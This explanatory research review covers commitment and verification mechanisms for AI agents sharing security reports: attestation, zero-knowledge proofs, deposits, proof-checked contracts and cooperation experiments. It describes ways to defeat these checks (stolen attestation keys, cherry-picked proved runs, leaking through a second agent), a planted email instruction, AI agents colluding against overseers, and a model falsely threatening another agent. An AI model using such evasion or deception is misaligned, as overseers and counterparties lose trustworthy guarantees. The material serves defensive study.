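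DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device with one rule for what to disclose to whom and another for how to act. Both rules depend on the devices the other players submit. If everyone submits the agreed device, they all disclose their information and follow the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others disclose nothing to that player and punish it. So the second country can choose to reveal its army only to a country that has already committed to splitting fairly and not attacking.

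With such devices, the possible equilibrium payoffs are exactly the achievable ones that give each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it. These include efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Being able to disclose information unconditionally isn't always enough to reach efficient outcomes, as the inspection shows.

The result rests on the strong assumptions that players can't fake what they disclose, that their devices can respond to one another, and that they all see the same trustworthy random signal. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough or able to bind itself in this way. In the pool, somebody would have to vouch for the disclosed data, just as somebody has to vouch for a sealed number.

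The agreed device also cooperates only with exact copies of itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a program, based on Oesterheld's idea, that discloses and cooperates if the other programs do. With more than two players, the number of simulations multiplies at each level, so the programs use a shared random signal to stop together. A cheat can still gain a little because the programs occasionally cooperate unconditionally. If they do so with a probability of 1% and the highest payoff is 5, the gain is at most about 0.1 by DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula.

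An agent that shows its source code may reveal its secrets before the other side has revealed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private data in a separate module. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the box allows. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

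### Is that the program B really runs?

So far, we have assumed that the program A reads is the one that acts for B. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that ensuring this is a practical obstacle, but they don't solve it. *Lean-Verified Handshake* gives machine-checked proofs about commitments between agents that can't inspect each other. The paper states that these proofs require a trusted source that reports the commitments truthfully, but it only sketches how hardware could provide one.

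In a model by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives only partial information about the other. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, at least when the players don't choose their programs at random. In the pool, both agents would then take. In the researchers' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this as a danger because they are concerned with AI agents colluding against the people who oversee them.

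Testing B on sample requests doesn't prove how it will behave on real ones. If B can tell the two apart, it can behave well on the samples and differently on all other requests. A needs evidence about the program itself, and that evidence must change if B runs a different program.

### Remote attestation

A processor with a trusted execution environment can produce such evidence. This protected area is meant to keep a program and its data from the machine's owner. Remote attestation works as follows:

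1. **Measurement.** B's processor loads the program into the protected area and computes a hash of it, called the measurement.
2. **Freshness.** A sends a new random number.
3. **Signature.** The program creates a key pair for its connection with A. The hardware signs the measurement, A's number and a hash of the public key.
4. **Check.** A follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip's maker. It checks that the random number is its own, and compares the measurement with the hash of a program it has already inspected.
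5. **Use.** A encrypts its report so that only the holder of the new private key, the program in the protected area, can read it.

Without the random number, B could present a signature made before it replaced the program. Without the public key, B could forward A's request to an honest machine and return that machine's answer, while a different program received the report.

The measurement is only a hash, so A has to know which program it stands for. B's principal can publish the source code, and A can build the program from it and hash the resulting file. This works only if everyone who builds the program gets exactly the same file. As with Tennenholtz's identical programs, the smallest change produces a mismatch. But here A can keep a list of approved measurements and add each new version after inspecting it, so B doesn't have to run the same program as A.

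### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation fails if someone extracts the signing key from the chip or changes data in the protected area. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on widely used server chips. All of them required physical access to the machine, in order to attach a device between its processor and its memory:

| Attack | Type of memory | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment |
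|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | about $50 |
| **WireTap** | DDR4 | Intel SGX | under $1,000 |
| **TEE.fail** | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which secretly redirects the processor's memory accesses. WireTap and TEE.fail, both from teams that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe the memory traffic. They work because these chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value recurs. Hash commitments without a salt have a similar weakness.

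The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks recovered keys that Intel machines use for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign a report for any program, even one that runs without protection. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines Nvidia's protection for AI programs on graphics chips, because that protection relies on the processor next to the chip.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks. A company that rents a server in a guarded data centre may accept that answer. But if B's principal owns the machine, attestation is supposed to protect A from the people who have physical access to it. A can insist that B run in a data centre that B's principal can't enter. A then needs separate evidence of where the machine is, such as a signed statement from the cloud provider, because a report signed with a stolen key doesn't show which machine it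 came from.

The payoffs determine how reliable attestation has to be. Suppose A shares if B's report checks out and takes without sharing if it doesn't. B can present a false report, which A believes with probability *p*, and then take without sharing. B gets 5 if A believes the report and 1 if not, which averages 1 + 4*p*. Honest sharing gives B 3, so B does better by cheating if *p* is above one half, before subtracting any expense of cheating.

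A stolen key works almost every time until the maker revokes it, and until then B gains 2 points per exchange. If one point is worth $10, B recovers the $1,000 cost of the equipment after 50 exchanges. Attestation by a machine that B's principal controls is therefore weak protection for a pool whose agents trade hundreds of reports, unless B also has a deposit or a reputation to lose.

### A known program with unpredictable behaviour

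If the hardware is sound and the measurement covers both B's language model and the code around it, A knows exactly what B runs but still can't work out what B will do. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that reading source code works much better for compact, deliberately designed systems than for opaque ones that emerge from large-scale training. It notes that researchers mostly can't explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, even with a complete map of their connections. A cautious program would find no proof that a large language model will share, so it would take.

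The model's behaviour also depends on text it receives after the measurement. Like an agent's certificate, the measurement stays correct even if B follows instructions planted in that text and sends the report to an outsider.

A can avoid this problem by asking for attestation of something simpler than the model. For example, it could send its report to a short, ordinary program in the protected area of B's machine. The program tells B's model whether a given version of a browser is affected, but releases the report only after the pool's operator has signed a statement that a fix exists. A can read the whole program beforehand, and perhaps prove that the program has no other way to release the text. Proof-carrying contracts also put the check outside the model.

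B's model then doesn't have to be predictable, because it never holds the report. But B can do less with what it receives. For example, if the program reveals only which versions are affected, B can't develop its own protection against the flaw. Each answer also discloses some information, and if the program answered more detailed questions, B might be able to reconstruct the flaw from many answers. A therefore has to limit both the kind and the number of questions.

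### Proving that a model produced an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. B first commits to its model's *weights*, the numbers set by training. Later it proves that a model with these weights produces a given output from a given input, without revealing the weights.

A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, so B can write a run of the network as a long list of equations. In Gabbay's translation of logic into polynomials, the claim *y* = 2*x* + 3 becomes (*y* − 2*x* − 3)², which is zero exactly when the claim is true. B can combine many claims by adding these squares, because the sum is zero only if every claim is true.

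Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a table of weights has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a table of inputs has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but B claims that the last number is 51. A can detect this as follows:

1. A picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. It multiplies the columns of the input table by them and adds the results, which gives 5 · 2 + 6 · 3 = 28 and 7 · 2 + 8 · 3 = 38.
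2. It multiplies the weights by this single column. The results are 28 + 2 · 38 = 104 and 3 · 28 + 4 · 38 = 236.
3. It combines the columns of B's claimed product with the same random numbers. This gives 19 · 2 + 22 · 3 = 104 and 43 · 2 + 51 · 3 = 239. Since 239 isn't 236, B's product is wrong.

Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns in full takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. A wrong product is very unlikely to pass if A picks its random numbers from a large range after B has fixed its claim. In a complete proof, similar checks run on committed values, so A never sees the weights. A hash can supply the random numbers, as it supplies the challenge in a Schnorr signature.

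Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, the zkGPT paper reported a proof in under 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Running either model without a proof takes seconds at most. At these speeds, B could prove how its model reached an important decision, such as whether to accept a contract, but not how it produced every message in a conversation.

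B can also choose what to prove. If its model answers "share" once in ten runs, B can repeat the question until it gets that answer and prove only that run. Or B can add an instruction to the input that makes the answer almost certain. To prevent both, A and B have to fix the input and any random numbers in advance, for instance with commitments from both sides. Even then, the proof shows only that the model produced the word "share".

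### What happens outside the proof

To be confident in any of these proofs, A has to trust the mechanism, meaning the chip, its key and the mathematics, and also trust that nothing outside the mechanism can defeat the promise. Researchers can test how well the mechanism holds by attacking the chip or examining the proof system. It is much harder to establish that B's principal has no other way to break the promise.

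For example, B may prove that it runs an approved program, while its principal runs a second agent on another machine. If B can pass A's report to the second agent, that agent can publish it, and B's attestation remains correct. A proof that an approved model produced B's answer has the same gap, because it doesn't rule out another model acting for the same principal. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly warns that an agent that opens itself to inspection may have secretly changed its environment beforehand. B could have set up a task last week that copies every file in a certain folder to an outside server, and inspecting B's code today wouldn't reveal it.

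The result of Duclaux and colleagues also applies here. If B's principal can break the promise through another agent without changing what A sees, the evidence about B gives the principal no reason to keep the promise.

How much A can learn therefore depends on what B has promised. If the promise concerns a report that only A has, A can encrypt the report for one attested program, and B will never receive a readable copy. But B may instead promise not to publish a flaw it found itself, or not to work on a flaw with anyone else for a month. B's principal can break such promises from any computer, so no proof about a single program can show that the promises will be kept.

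## What can hold an agent to a promise it has signed?

B has signed a promise not to publish A's report before a fix exists, but A has no proof that B or its principal will keep it. The promise can still be worth relying on if something outside B makes breaking it costly or impossible. A deposit or a court can make a breach costly, and a checkpoint between B and its tools can make some breaches impossible.

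### How large does a deposit have to be?

Each member of the pool can lock a deposit in a smart contract, which returns it when the member leaves unless someone shows that the member cheated. If A shares, B gets 5 for only taking and 3 for sharing, so cheating gains it 2. Suppose a cheat loses its deposit *D* with probability *p*. Cheating then pays 5 − *pD* on average, which is less than 3 if

*pD* > 2.

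*D* has to be more than 2.5 if the pool catches 80% of cheats, and more than 8 if it catches only 25%. If B can cheat in ten exchanges before anyone reacts, it gains 20 but loses only one deposit, so at *p* = 0.8 the deposit has to be more than 25. The pool can keep deposits smaller by limiting how many exchanges a member may have open at once.

Some breaches leave no evidence. If B finds a flaw and keeps it to itself, nobody else knows there was anything to share, so *p* is close to zero and no deposit is large enough. Deposits work best when the breach itself produces the evidence. If B signs two contracts that each promise exclusive cooperation in October, anyone who obtains both can submit them, and the smart contract can check the signatures on its own.

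The pool may also punish members who did nothing wrong. If an honest member loses its deposit with probability *f*, sharing pays 3 − *fD*, and the deposit deters cheating only if (*p* − *f*)*D* > 2. But honest members will leave if sharing pays less than the 1 they get from refusing to deal, so *fD* must also stay below 2. A deposit can meet both conditions only if *f* is less than half of *p*. With *p* = 0.8, any deposit between about 2.9 and 20 works if *f* = 0.1, but no deposit works if *f* = 0.4.

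The choice of who receives a forfeited deposit affects how many accusations are false. If A gets B's deposit, A has a reason to accuse B of a leak that never happened. If the contract destroys the deposit, A loses that reason but also has less reason to spend effort exposing real cheats.

For most breaches, someone also has to report the breach to the smart contract, and B can offer that reporter up to *D* to stay silent. If five reporters decide by majority, B has to bribe three.

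### Commitments under attack on trading ledgers

Sun and colleagues use the term "decentralised commitment devices" for tools that bind agents through cryptography and a shared ledger, without a central operator that everyone has to trust. Trading programs already use them with several million to billions of dollars at stake, so blockchain trading is a useful test of how commitments hold up when people can earn money by undermining them.

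On these ledgers, a trader signs an order that takes effect once a *block producer* adds it to the ledger. The producer reads the order before adding it. If A has committed to pay up to 110 for a token that costs 100, the producer can buy the token at 100 and sell it to A at 110. This fulfils A's commitment exactly, but A pays 10 more than necessary. Traders call the profit available from choosing and ordering transactions *maximal extractable value*.

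Sun and colleagues illustrate a related problem with two cars at an intersection. A random signal always tells one car to stop. It usually tells the other to drive fast, and sometimes to drive cautiously. The stopped car gets 2 points, a fast car gets 7 and a cautious one gets 6. If both obey, each averages about 4.3. But a car told to drive cautiously would get 7 by driving fast, so it has a reason to disobey. That reason disappears if each car commits to destroying more than 1 of its own points whenever it disobeys.

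The penalty keeps the cars following the signal but doesn't prevent the signal from being rigged. A car that always received "fast" would get 7, so it could pay whoever runs the signal 2 each time and still come out ahead. Because the signal is supposed to be random, a single "fast" doesn't prove it was rigged. The same problem arises in the pool if an operator draws lots to decide which member has to share first.

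Sun and colleagues describe two ways to protect a commitment's integrity. Its designers can build in cryptographic proofs that it worked correctly, or they can monitor it as it runs and punish violations. In 2023, most real systems relied on monitoring, partly because proofs made even small neural networks take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Monitoring avoids this slowdown, but it fails when a single violation can be extraordinarily profitable.

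In April 2023, somebody exploited such an imbalance on Ethereum and caused losses of $20 million. Each block producer had to deposit 32 ether, then worth less than $60,000, so even the certainty of losing it all could not have deterred someone who stood to gain $20 million. The pool's members face the same problem with the rare report that is worth a fortune to an attacker.

A reliable device can also carry out a commitment based on false inputs. Sun and colleagues note that users sometimes misreport their preferences even to their own agents if this gets them a better deal. If agents rely on a mediator to confirm which program each of them runs, the mediator can take bribes to lie, and perhaps no single agent will have the evidence to expose it.

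The ledgers have since added tools made for agents. ERC-8004, a standard that reached Ethereum's main network in January 2026, provides registers for agents' identities, their reputations and checks of their work. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web3 × AI Agents*, whose updated data run to September 2026, counted 530,266 registered identities on 16 ledgers, though one party can hold many of them. They also counted 432,913 payments on one ledger through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services. They conclude that many people have adopted these standards but that the economic activity behind them remains limited.

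### A gate that checks every action

A deposit punishes B only after A's report is public. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi want to prevent the breach itself, and in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* they describe a gate, called the Airlock, through which an agent has to pass every action. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has four main parts:

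- **Clauses**, which must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- **A goal**, which is to have confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa.
- **An escrow** of €300, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives it once its agent proves that it has reached the goal. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets it back.
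- **An expert** for questions that no formula can settle. Here, both sides agree on a language model and a prompt for rating hotels.

The agency's agent runs in a sandbox inside the Airlock, and both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock's software before they sign. The Airlock keeps the passport and the escrow. The agent can act on the outside world only by calling the contract's tools, and each call works as follows:

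1. The agent names the action it wants and attaches a mathematical proof that the action is allowed.
2. The Airlock works out for itself what the agent has to prove. It uses the clauses, a description of everything the tool might do, and the information that the agent can see.
3. A small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

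The agent has to prove that, in every situation consistent with what it can see, the clauses will stay true throughout the action. Suppose it has already committed €900 and wants to book a hotel for up to €1,200. The total could reach €2,100, so no valid proof exists. If the agent limits the hotel booking to €700, the total can't exceed €1,600, and the proof is simple arithmetic. Preparing a proof takes time, so the proof also has to cover anything that may change before the action starts.

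A conventional system would need a fixed rule, such as a limit of €650 per night. That would keep the trip within budget but forbid an expensive first night followed by two cheap ones. With proofs, the agent can divide the budget as it likes. Proofs are easy to check even when they are difficult to find. The agent can leave the search to another AI system, because an invalid proof will fail the check whoever wrote it.

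In the paper's sample session, the agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again, it gets the same recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email instructing it to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock rejects that too. Both actions fail because they lack a valid proof, so the Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the planted instruction. Once the agent proves it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays out the €300 without asking the family, so the family can't refuse to pay.

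### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the clauses hold throughout the contract, even if an attacker controls the agent. The clauses hold because the Airlock starts the contract only in a state that satisfies them and accepts only actions that preserve them. Between actions, a control routine keeps the clauses satisfied and closes the contract if waiting any longer could break one.

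They also prove that a standard contract ends in at most one of three ways. It may never start because its conditions aren't met, it may pay out after the agent has proved the goal, or it may stop for an agreed reason, such as a refused visa. Once a contract with a deadline has started, the payout or the closing procedure begins by that deadline.

None of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, but the parties still have to trust quite a lot:

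| What has to be true | How it could fail on the trip |
|---|---|
| **The checker accepts only valid proofs** | a bug lets a false proof through |
| **The tool descriptions are complete** | a failed booking can leave a reservation that the description omits |
| **The control routine keeps to the clauses** | it starts the refund too late |
| **The Airlock runs as specified** | someone swaps the action after the check |
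| **The records match the world** | the payment company charges more than the agreed limit |
| **The clauses and goal express what the parties want** | the agent books each night in a different city |
| **The agent can act only through the Airlock** | it still has its own access to the mailbox |

Good design can make some of these failures less likely. For example, the Airlock records each payment instruction before sending it, because the payment company might charge the account before it confirms anything. The Airlock keeps the record even if no answer arrives. The recorded total therefore covers every charge the company may make, as long as the company respects the limit on each instruction.

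Even proof checkers have bugs. Tristan Stérin used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for them and found seven ways to make Rocq, a widely used checker, accept a false statement. Rocq's developers fixed these bugs. He found none in the official kernel of Lean, the system that Ciliberto and colleagues use. Running several independently written checkers would further reduce the risk of accepting a false statement.

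The theorems don't guarantee that the agent will complete the job. If it can't find the proofs in time, the family gets its money back but no trip. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet measured how often agents find the proofs they need or what resources this takes, and they leave both questions to a future evaluation. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract. They leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a second paper, so the results don't yet apply to a pool of forty members.

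A clause in a single agreement between A and B could forbid B from sending A's report anywhere until the operator has confirmed a fix. If B's model runs on an outside company's servers, that company would still see the report. A clause also can't make B share its own findings, because the gate can only stop actions. To encourage sharing, the contract could return B's deposit only after B proves that it has submitted a report, but someone would have to judge whether the report is any good.

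*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach with simpler rules. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, its contracts limit an agent's actions, spending and disclosures, and a program can always decide whether an action complies. The agent therefore doesn't have to find proofs, but the contracts can express fewer conditions. The authors used Lean to check the core of their theory, but they say this doesn't show that a real system's monitor sees everything the agent does.

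### When agents only need assurance

Some agents want to cooperate but fear that the others won't. A deposit can create this situation. Suppose the pool punishes only members who take while the other side shares, with a deposit of 3 and a detection rate of 80%. Taking from a sharer is then worth 5 − 2.4 = 2.6:

| | B shares | B only takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.6 |
| **A only takes** | 2.6, 0 | 1, 1 |

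A now does best by sharing if B shares, but still does best by taking if B takes. Game theorists call this a *Stag Hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. If A thinks B is equally likely to share or take, A expects an average of 1.5 from sharing and 1.8 from taking. Both may therefore take, although neither wants to cheat the other.

In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras studies a wrapper through which all agents declare their moves. A simple wrapper might make agents A and B both share if both have declared "share", and otherwise make both take. A gets 3 if both declare "share" and 1 otherwise. Declaring "share" is therefore *weakly dominant*, because it never leaves A worse off than declaring "take" and sometimes leaves it better off. Both declaring "take" is still stable, because neither agent gains by changing its declaration alone, but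 both do worse than if they had declared "share".

Ondras proves in Lean that his wrapper makes declaring cooperation weakly dominant in every two-player game with the payoff order of a Stag Hunt, and in a corresponding class of games with more players. He also proves that mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome that isn't worse for everyone than another stable outcome. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic test of such proofs. The build fails if a later edit makes any of the 56 definitions and theorems rely on an extra axiom.

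The remaining assumption is that each agent truthfully declares what it intends to do. This is easier to accept in a Stag Hunt than in the original game. Once B knows that A will share, B gets 3 for keeping its word and only 2.6 for breaking it. In the original game, B would get 5 for declaring "share" and then taking. The wrapper could prevent this only if it controlled B's move, as the Airlock does. The wrapper therefore helps agents that lack confidence in one another, but it can't replace the deposit that gives them a reason to be honest.

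### What if the enforced terms are wrong?

Strict enforcement can do harm if the terms don't match what the parties meant. They may have made a mistake in programming a good rule, or the rule itself may have been bad even though the code followed it exactly. Two blockchain failures illustrate the difference.

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from it by exploiting the fact that the contract sent an investor's withdrawal before setting their balance to zero. Suppose the attacker had a balance of 10. When the 10 arrived, the attacker's program immediately requested another withdrawal. The balance was still 10, so the contract paid again, and this repeated many times before the contract updated the balance. An attempt to prove that no investor could withdraw more than their balance would have exposed the error.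 Most of Ethereum's users then switched to an altered ledger that returned the money, which shows that the people who run a ledger can reverse even a smart contract's payments.

Terra collapsed in May 2022 even though its code worked as specified. It had issued a digital coin, UST, that was supposed to be worth one dollar. Anyone could exchange a UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, another of Terra's coins. When people lost confidence and exchanged UST in large numbers, the new LUNA pushed down LUNA's price, so each further exchange created even more. One UST created one eightieth of a LUNA when LUNA's price was $80, and ten LUNA when it was ten cents. The two coins lost about $45 billion in market value in under a week. The designers had not accounted for the possibility that nobody would want to buy LUNA.

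A formal proof can catch an error like the DAO's but not one like Terra's, unless someone thinks to include the missing condition. The pool could easily make a mistake like Terra's. If its clause says that B may not "publish" a report, B can sell the report privately without breaking the clause. An agent that looks hard for profitable actions within the rules is likely to find such gaps.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI systems to help draft contracts and to search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but nobody wants, such as a flight and a hotel booked for different dates. The parties could then correct the contract before signing. They also recommend reusing templates that others have already reviewed. Both ideas are sensible but untested. The terms can be vaguer if the parties agree on an expert to judge them, but the expert's judgement can also be manipulated. For example,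 a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating from the model that assesses it.

### Taking the principal to court

People usually enforce contracts through courts. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the law generally doesn't treat an AI agent as a person that can answer for a breach. The people or companies behind the agent may be liable, so A would sue B's principal.

A court can handle several problems that the other methods can't. It can decide what "publish" was supposed to mean, and in many countries it can order a company to hand over its records. It can also hold the principal responsible for a leak through a second agent on another machine, which neither the Airlock nor any proof about B's program would reveal. The court may also make the principal pay far more than it deposited.

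But a court acts slowly, and a payment can't make a published flaw secret again. A lawsuit also costs too much for small breaches. If one point in the game is worth $10, B gains $20 by cheating once, and nobody will sue over $20. A deposit suits such cases because the smart contract can collect it automatically. For a leak that causes $1 million in damage, a deposit of a few points is trivial, but even a one-in-ten chance of having to pay for the damage would cost the principal $100,000 on average.

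This threat works only if the principal has something to lose. If a principal runs its agent through a company that owns almost nothing, a court judgment is worth little. The pool can ask such members for a larger deposit or for insurance. An insurer would have to decide in advance which breaches it covers and what evidence it accepts, so it probably wouldn't pay for a leak that nobody can trace.

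## Do agents cooperate more when they can commit and exclude, and who loses?

Experiments suggest that AI agents reach better joint results when contracts bind them, but the gains are often unequal. In every experiment described here, the game software enforced the contracts, so nobody could steal a key, bribe a witness or act through a second machine. The experiments therefore tested how agents behave under perfect enforcement, not whether cryptography can provide it.

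### Contracts between learning programs

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, who played a game many times and adjusted their behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. One agent could propose a contract that moved reward between agents depending on what they did, and any other agent could veto it.

In the pool, such a contract could make an agent that takes from a sharer pay the sharer 2.5. If the other agent shares, sharing then earns 3 and taking earns 2.5. If the other agent takes, sharing earns 2.5 and taking earns 1. Each agent therefore does better by sharing, whatever the other does.

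With contracts, groups of two, four and eight agents reached the best joint result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a harder game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but only eating apples earns reward. Contracts let the agents transfer reward to one another for each piece of waste removed. Ordinary training often failed in the larger groups, but the researchers got good results by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, so that they learned what each contract was worth. The software changed the rewards directly, so no agent could break a contract it had accepted.

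Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that if only one agent can propose a contract and it has enough contracts to choose from, every stable outcome gives the group the highest possible total. But the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the pool, A and B get 1 each without a contract and 3 each if both share. B accepts any contract that leaves it with at least 1, so A can demand a signing fee of 2, which gives A 5 and B 1. If several agents can make proposals, the total can fall too, because one of them may use its proposal to improve its position in the next negotiation.

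*FRP-38*, a project at the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, tested similar contracts with Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its results appeared in *Get It Cooperating*, a paper by Yan, Jiang and colleagues. Contracts helped a great deal in simple simulated games and had mixed effects in complex ones, although the project's summary gives no figures. Agents can lose by agreeing to contracts too readily. GPT-4 sometimes agreed not to pick nearby apples even where they were plentiful, then picked them and paid the penalty.

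### Contracts compared with reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways to support cooperation. Agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games, in which they could undercut each other's prices, had to trust a partner to share returns, or paid into a common pot. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and tested the models in all combinations.

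In the results, 0 is what agents earn if all act selfishly, and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate:

| Arrangement | How it works | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | agents meet once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation** | partners change, but each agent sees its partner's recent moves | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | the same agents meet again with a probability of 80% | 0.59 | 0.99 |
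| **Mediator** | agents can let a program with published rules move for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | agents pay one another depending on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

"After selection" refers to a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Models that do badly under an arrangement mostly disappear, so this column mainly describes models that use it well.

Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o almost always made the selfish move. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had reported that reasoning models become free-riders in games with a common pot. Tewolde and colleagues found the same behaviour in models that don't reason at length.

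For contracts and mediators, each agent made a proposal, the agents voted, and each could still reject the winning proposal. Contracts produced the highest average but also large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, though its results varied widely, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

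The reputation result is the most relevant to credentials because the simulator gave agents accurate records of their partners' recent moves, which signatures and verified identities are meant to make possible. Cooperation still reached only 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when agents also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. A reliable record therefore helps only if agents respond to it sensibly, which these models often failed to do.

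### Contracts in code and in plain language

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, published in July 2026, the agents wrote their own contracts. Two copies of one model, Red and Blue, each had to cross a board of sixteen coloured squares. Entering a square used up a chip of its colour. Each agent had two green chips, for the start and the goal, and the rest of Red's chips were red and the rest of Blue's were blue. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

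The agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they could also break these promises. In some games they could first negotiate a binding contract of one of three kinds:

- **Squares, in code.** The contract lists the squares that each agent will pay for. The game transfers the chip automatically, and an agent that has run out of chips scores zero.
- **Squares, in plain language.** The negotiation itself serves as the contract. At each move, another language model reads it and decides whether it covers the move.
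- **Points, in code.** An agent that reaches the goal gives the other an agreed number of its 20 points.

The researchers tested six models on 80 boards:

| Contract | Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 77% | 60% |
| **Squares, in code** | 89% | 79% |
| **Squares, in plain language** | 75% | 57% |
| **Points, in code** | 78% | 62% |

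The benefit varied by model. With code contracts for squares, the larger Qwen model's joint success rate rose from 44% to 80%. Llama 4 Maverick already succeeded in 95% of games and didn't improve.

Plain-language contracts did poorly because the agents relied too much on what they had agreed. On boards where each agent needed two chips from the other, the average contract covered only about 1.3 squares per agent. The agents still had to trade for the rest, but often refused. They gave the contract as a reason in 94% of these refusals, compared with 74% under code contracts, possibly because a code contract lists the squares it covers, which makes it easier to notice what is missing. The judge's mistakes don't explain the poor result, because only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved were wrong.

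Contracts didn't make the agents much more honest. The agents broke 32% of their non-binding promises without a contract and 29% with a code contract for squares. Contracts helped because the agents had to rely on such promises less often. In a version where agents swapped chips on the spot, code contracts raised the joint reward only from 81% to 84%. This suggests contracts are most useful when one agent has to act first and wait for the other, as in the pool.

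### Who gained from the contracts?

On half of the boards, Red could reach the goal alone but Blue needed Red's help. On these boards, code contracts for squares raised Blue's reward by 68% and didn't significantly change Red's. The weaker agent gained more, partly because Red rarely used its advantage.

Contracts about points were much less equal. On the same boards, 39% of these contracts gave points to only one agent. Red always opened the negotiation and secured about 60% of the negotiated points even when neither agent had a stronger position. When Red was stronger and presented its offer as final, it gained 7.4 points on average. In one game, Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely warned that the other agent would score 0 if it refused an offer, although each agent could reach the goal alone.

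In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger agent averaged 12.9 points when both agents could see each other's chips and best route, and 5.1 when they couldn't. An agent that needs help therefore has a reason to hide how badly it needs it, and selective disclosure can let it do so. The pool's credentials should not reveal which members depend most on the pool's reports.

These results come from copies of the same model playing each other once, and five of the six models played each board only once per contract type. The game also held all the players' chips. A smart contract could hold tokens too, but it couldn't verify whether a flaw report has any value.

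None of these experiments required agents to prove membership or risk exclusion for failing to do so. The nearest equivalent is a mediator that cooperates only if every agent lets it choose their move. The experiments are therefore much better evidence on commitment than on exclusion.

### Commitment can support unfair deals

In theory, the power to commit doesn't favour cooperation over other outcomes. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) proves that, in two-player games, conditional commitments can support every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. Programs that read each other can support the same payoffs, but conditional commitments need only simple devices to do so, and players in the paper's model remain free to play without committing.

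In the pool, the theorem allows all of these outcomes, among others:

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both take** | 1 | 1 |
| **Both share** | 3 | 3 |
| **B always shares, A takes 60% of the time** | 4.2 | 1.2 |

To get the last outcome, A commits to sharing 40% of the time if B always shares, and to taking every time otherwise. B gets 1.2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts. A would also prefer an equal deal to no deal, but B can't bargain for one because A can no longer change its terms. A could take up to two thirds of the time before B would do better by refusing.

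Tewolde and colleagues note that mutual selfishness remains a stable outcome under all four of their arrangements, so the high scores in their experiments also depended on the models choosing a better outcome. Christoffersen and colleagues could guarantee the highest total payoff because their rules let one agent make a single final offer. Rules about who may propose terms, and when, can affect the result as much as enforcement does.

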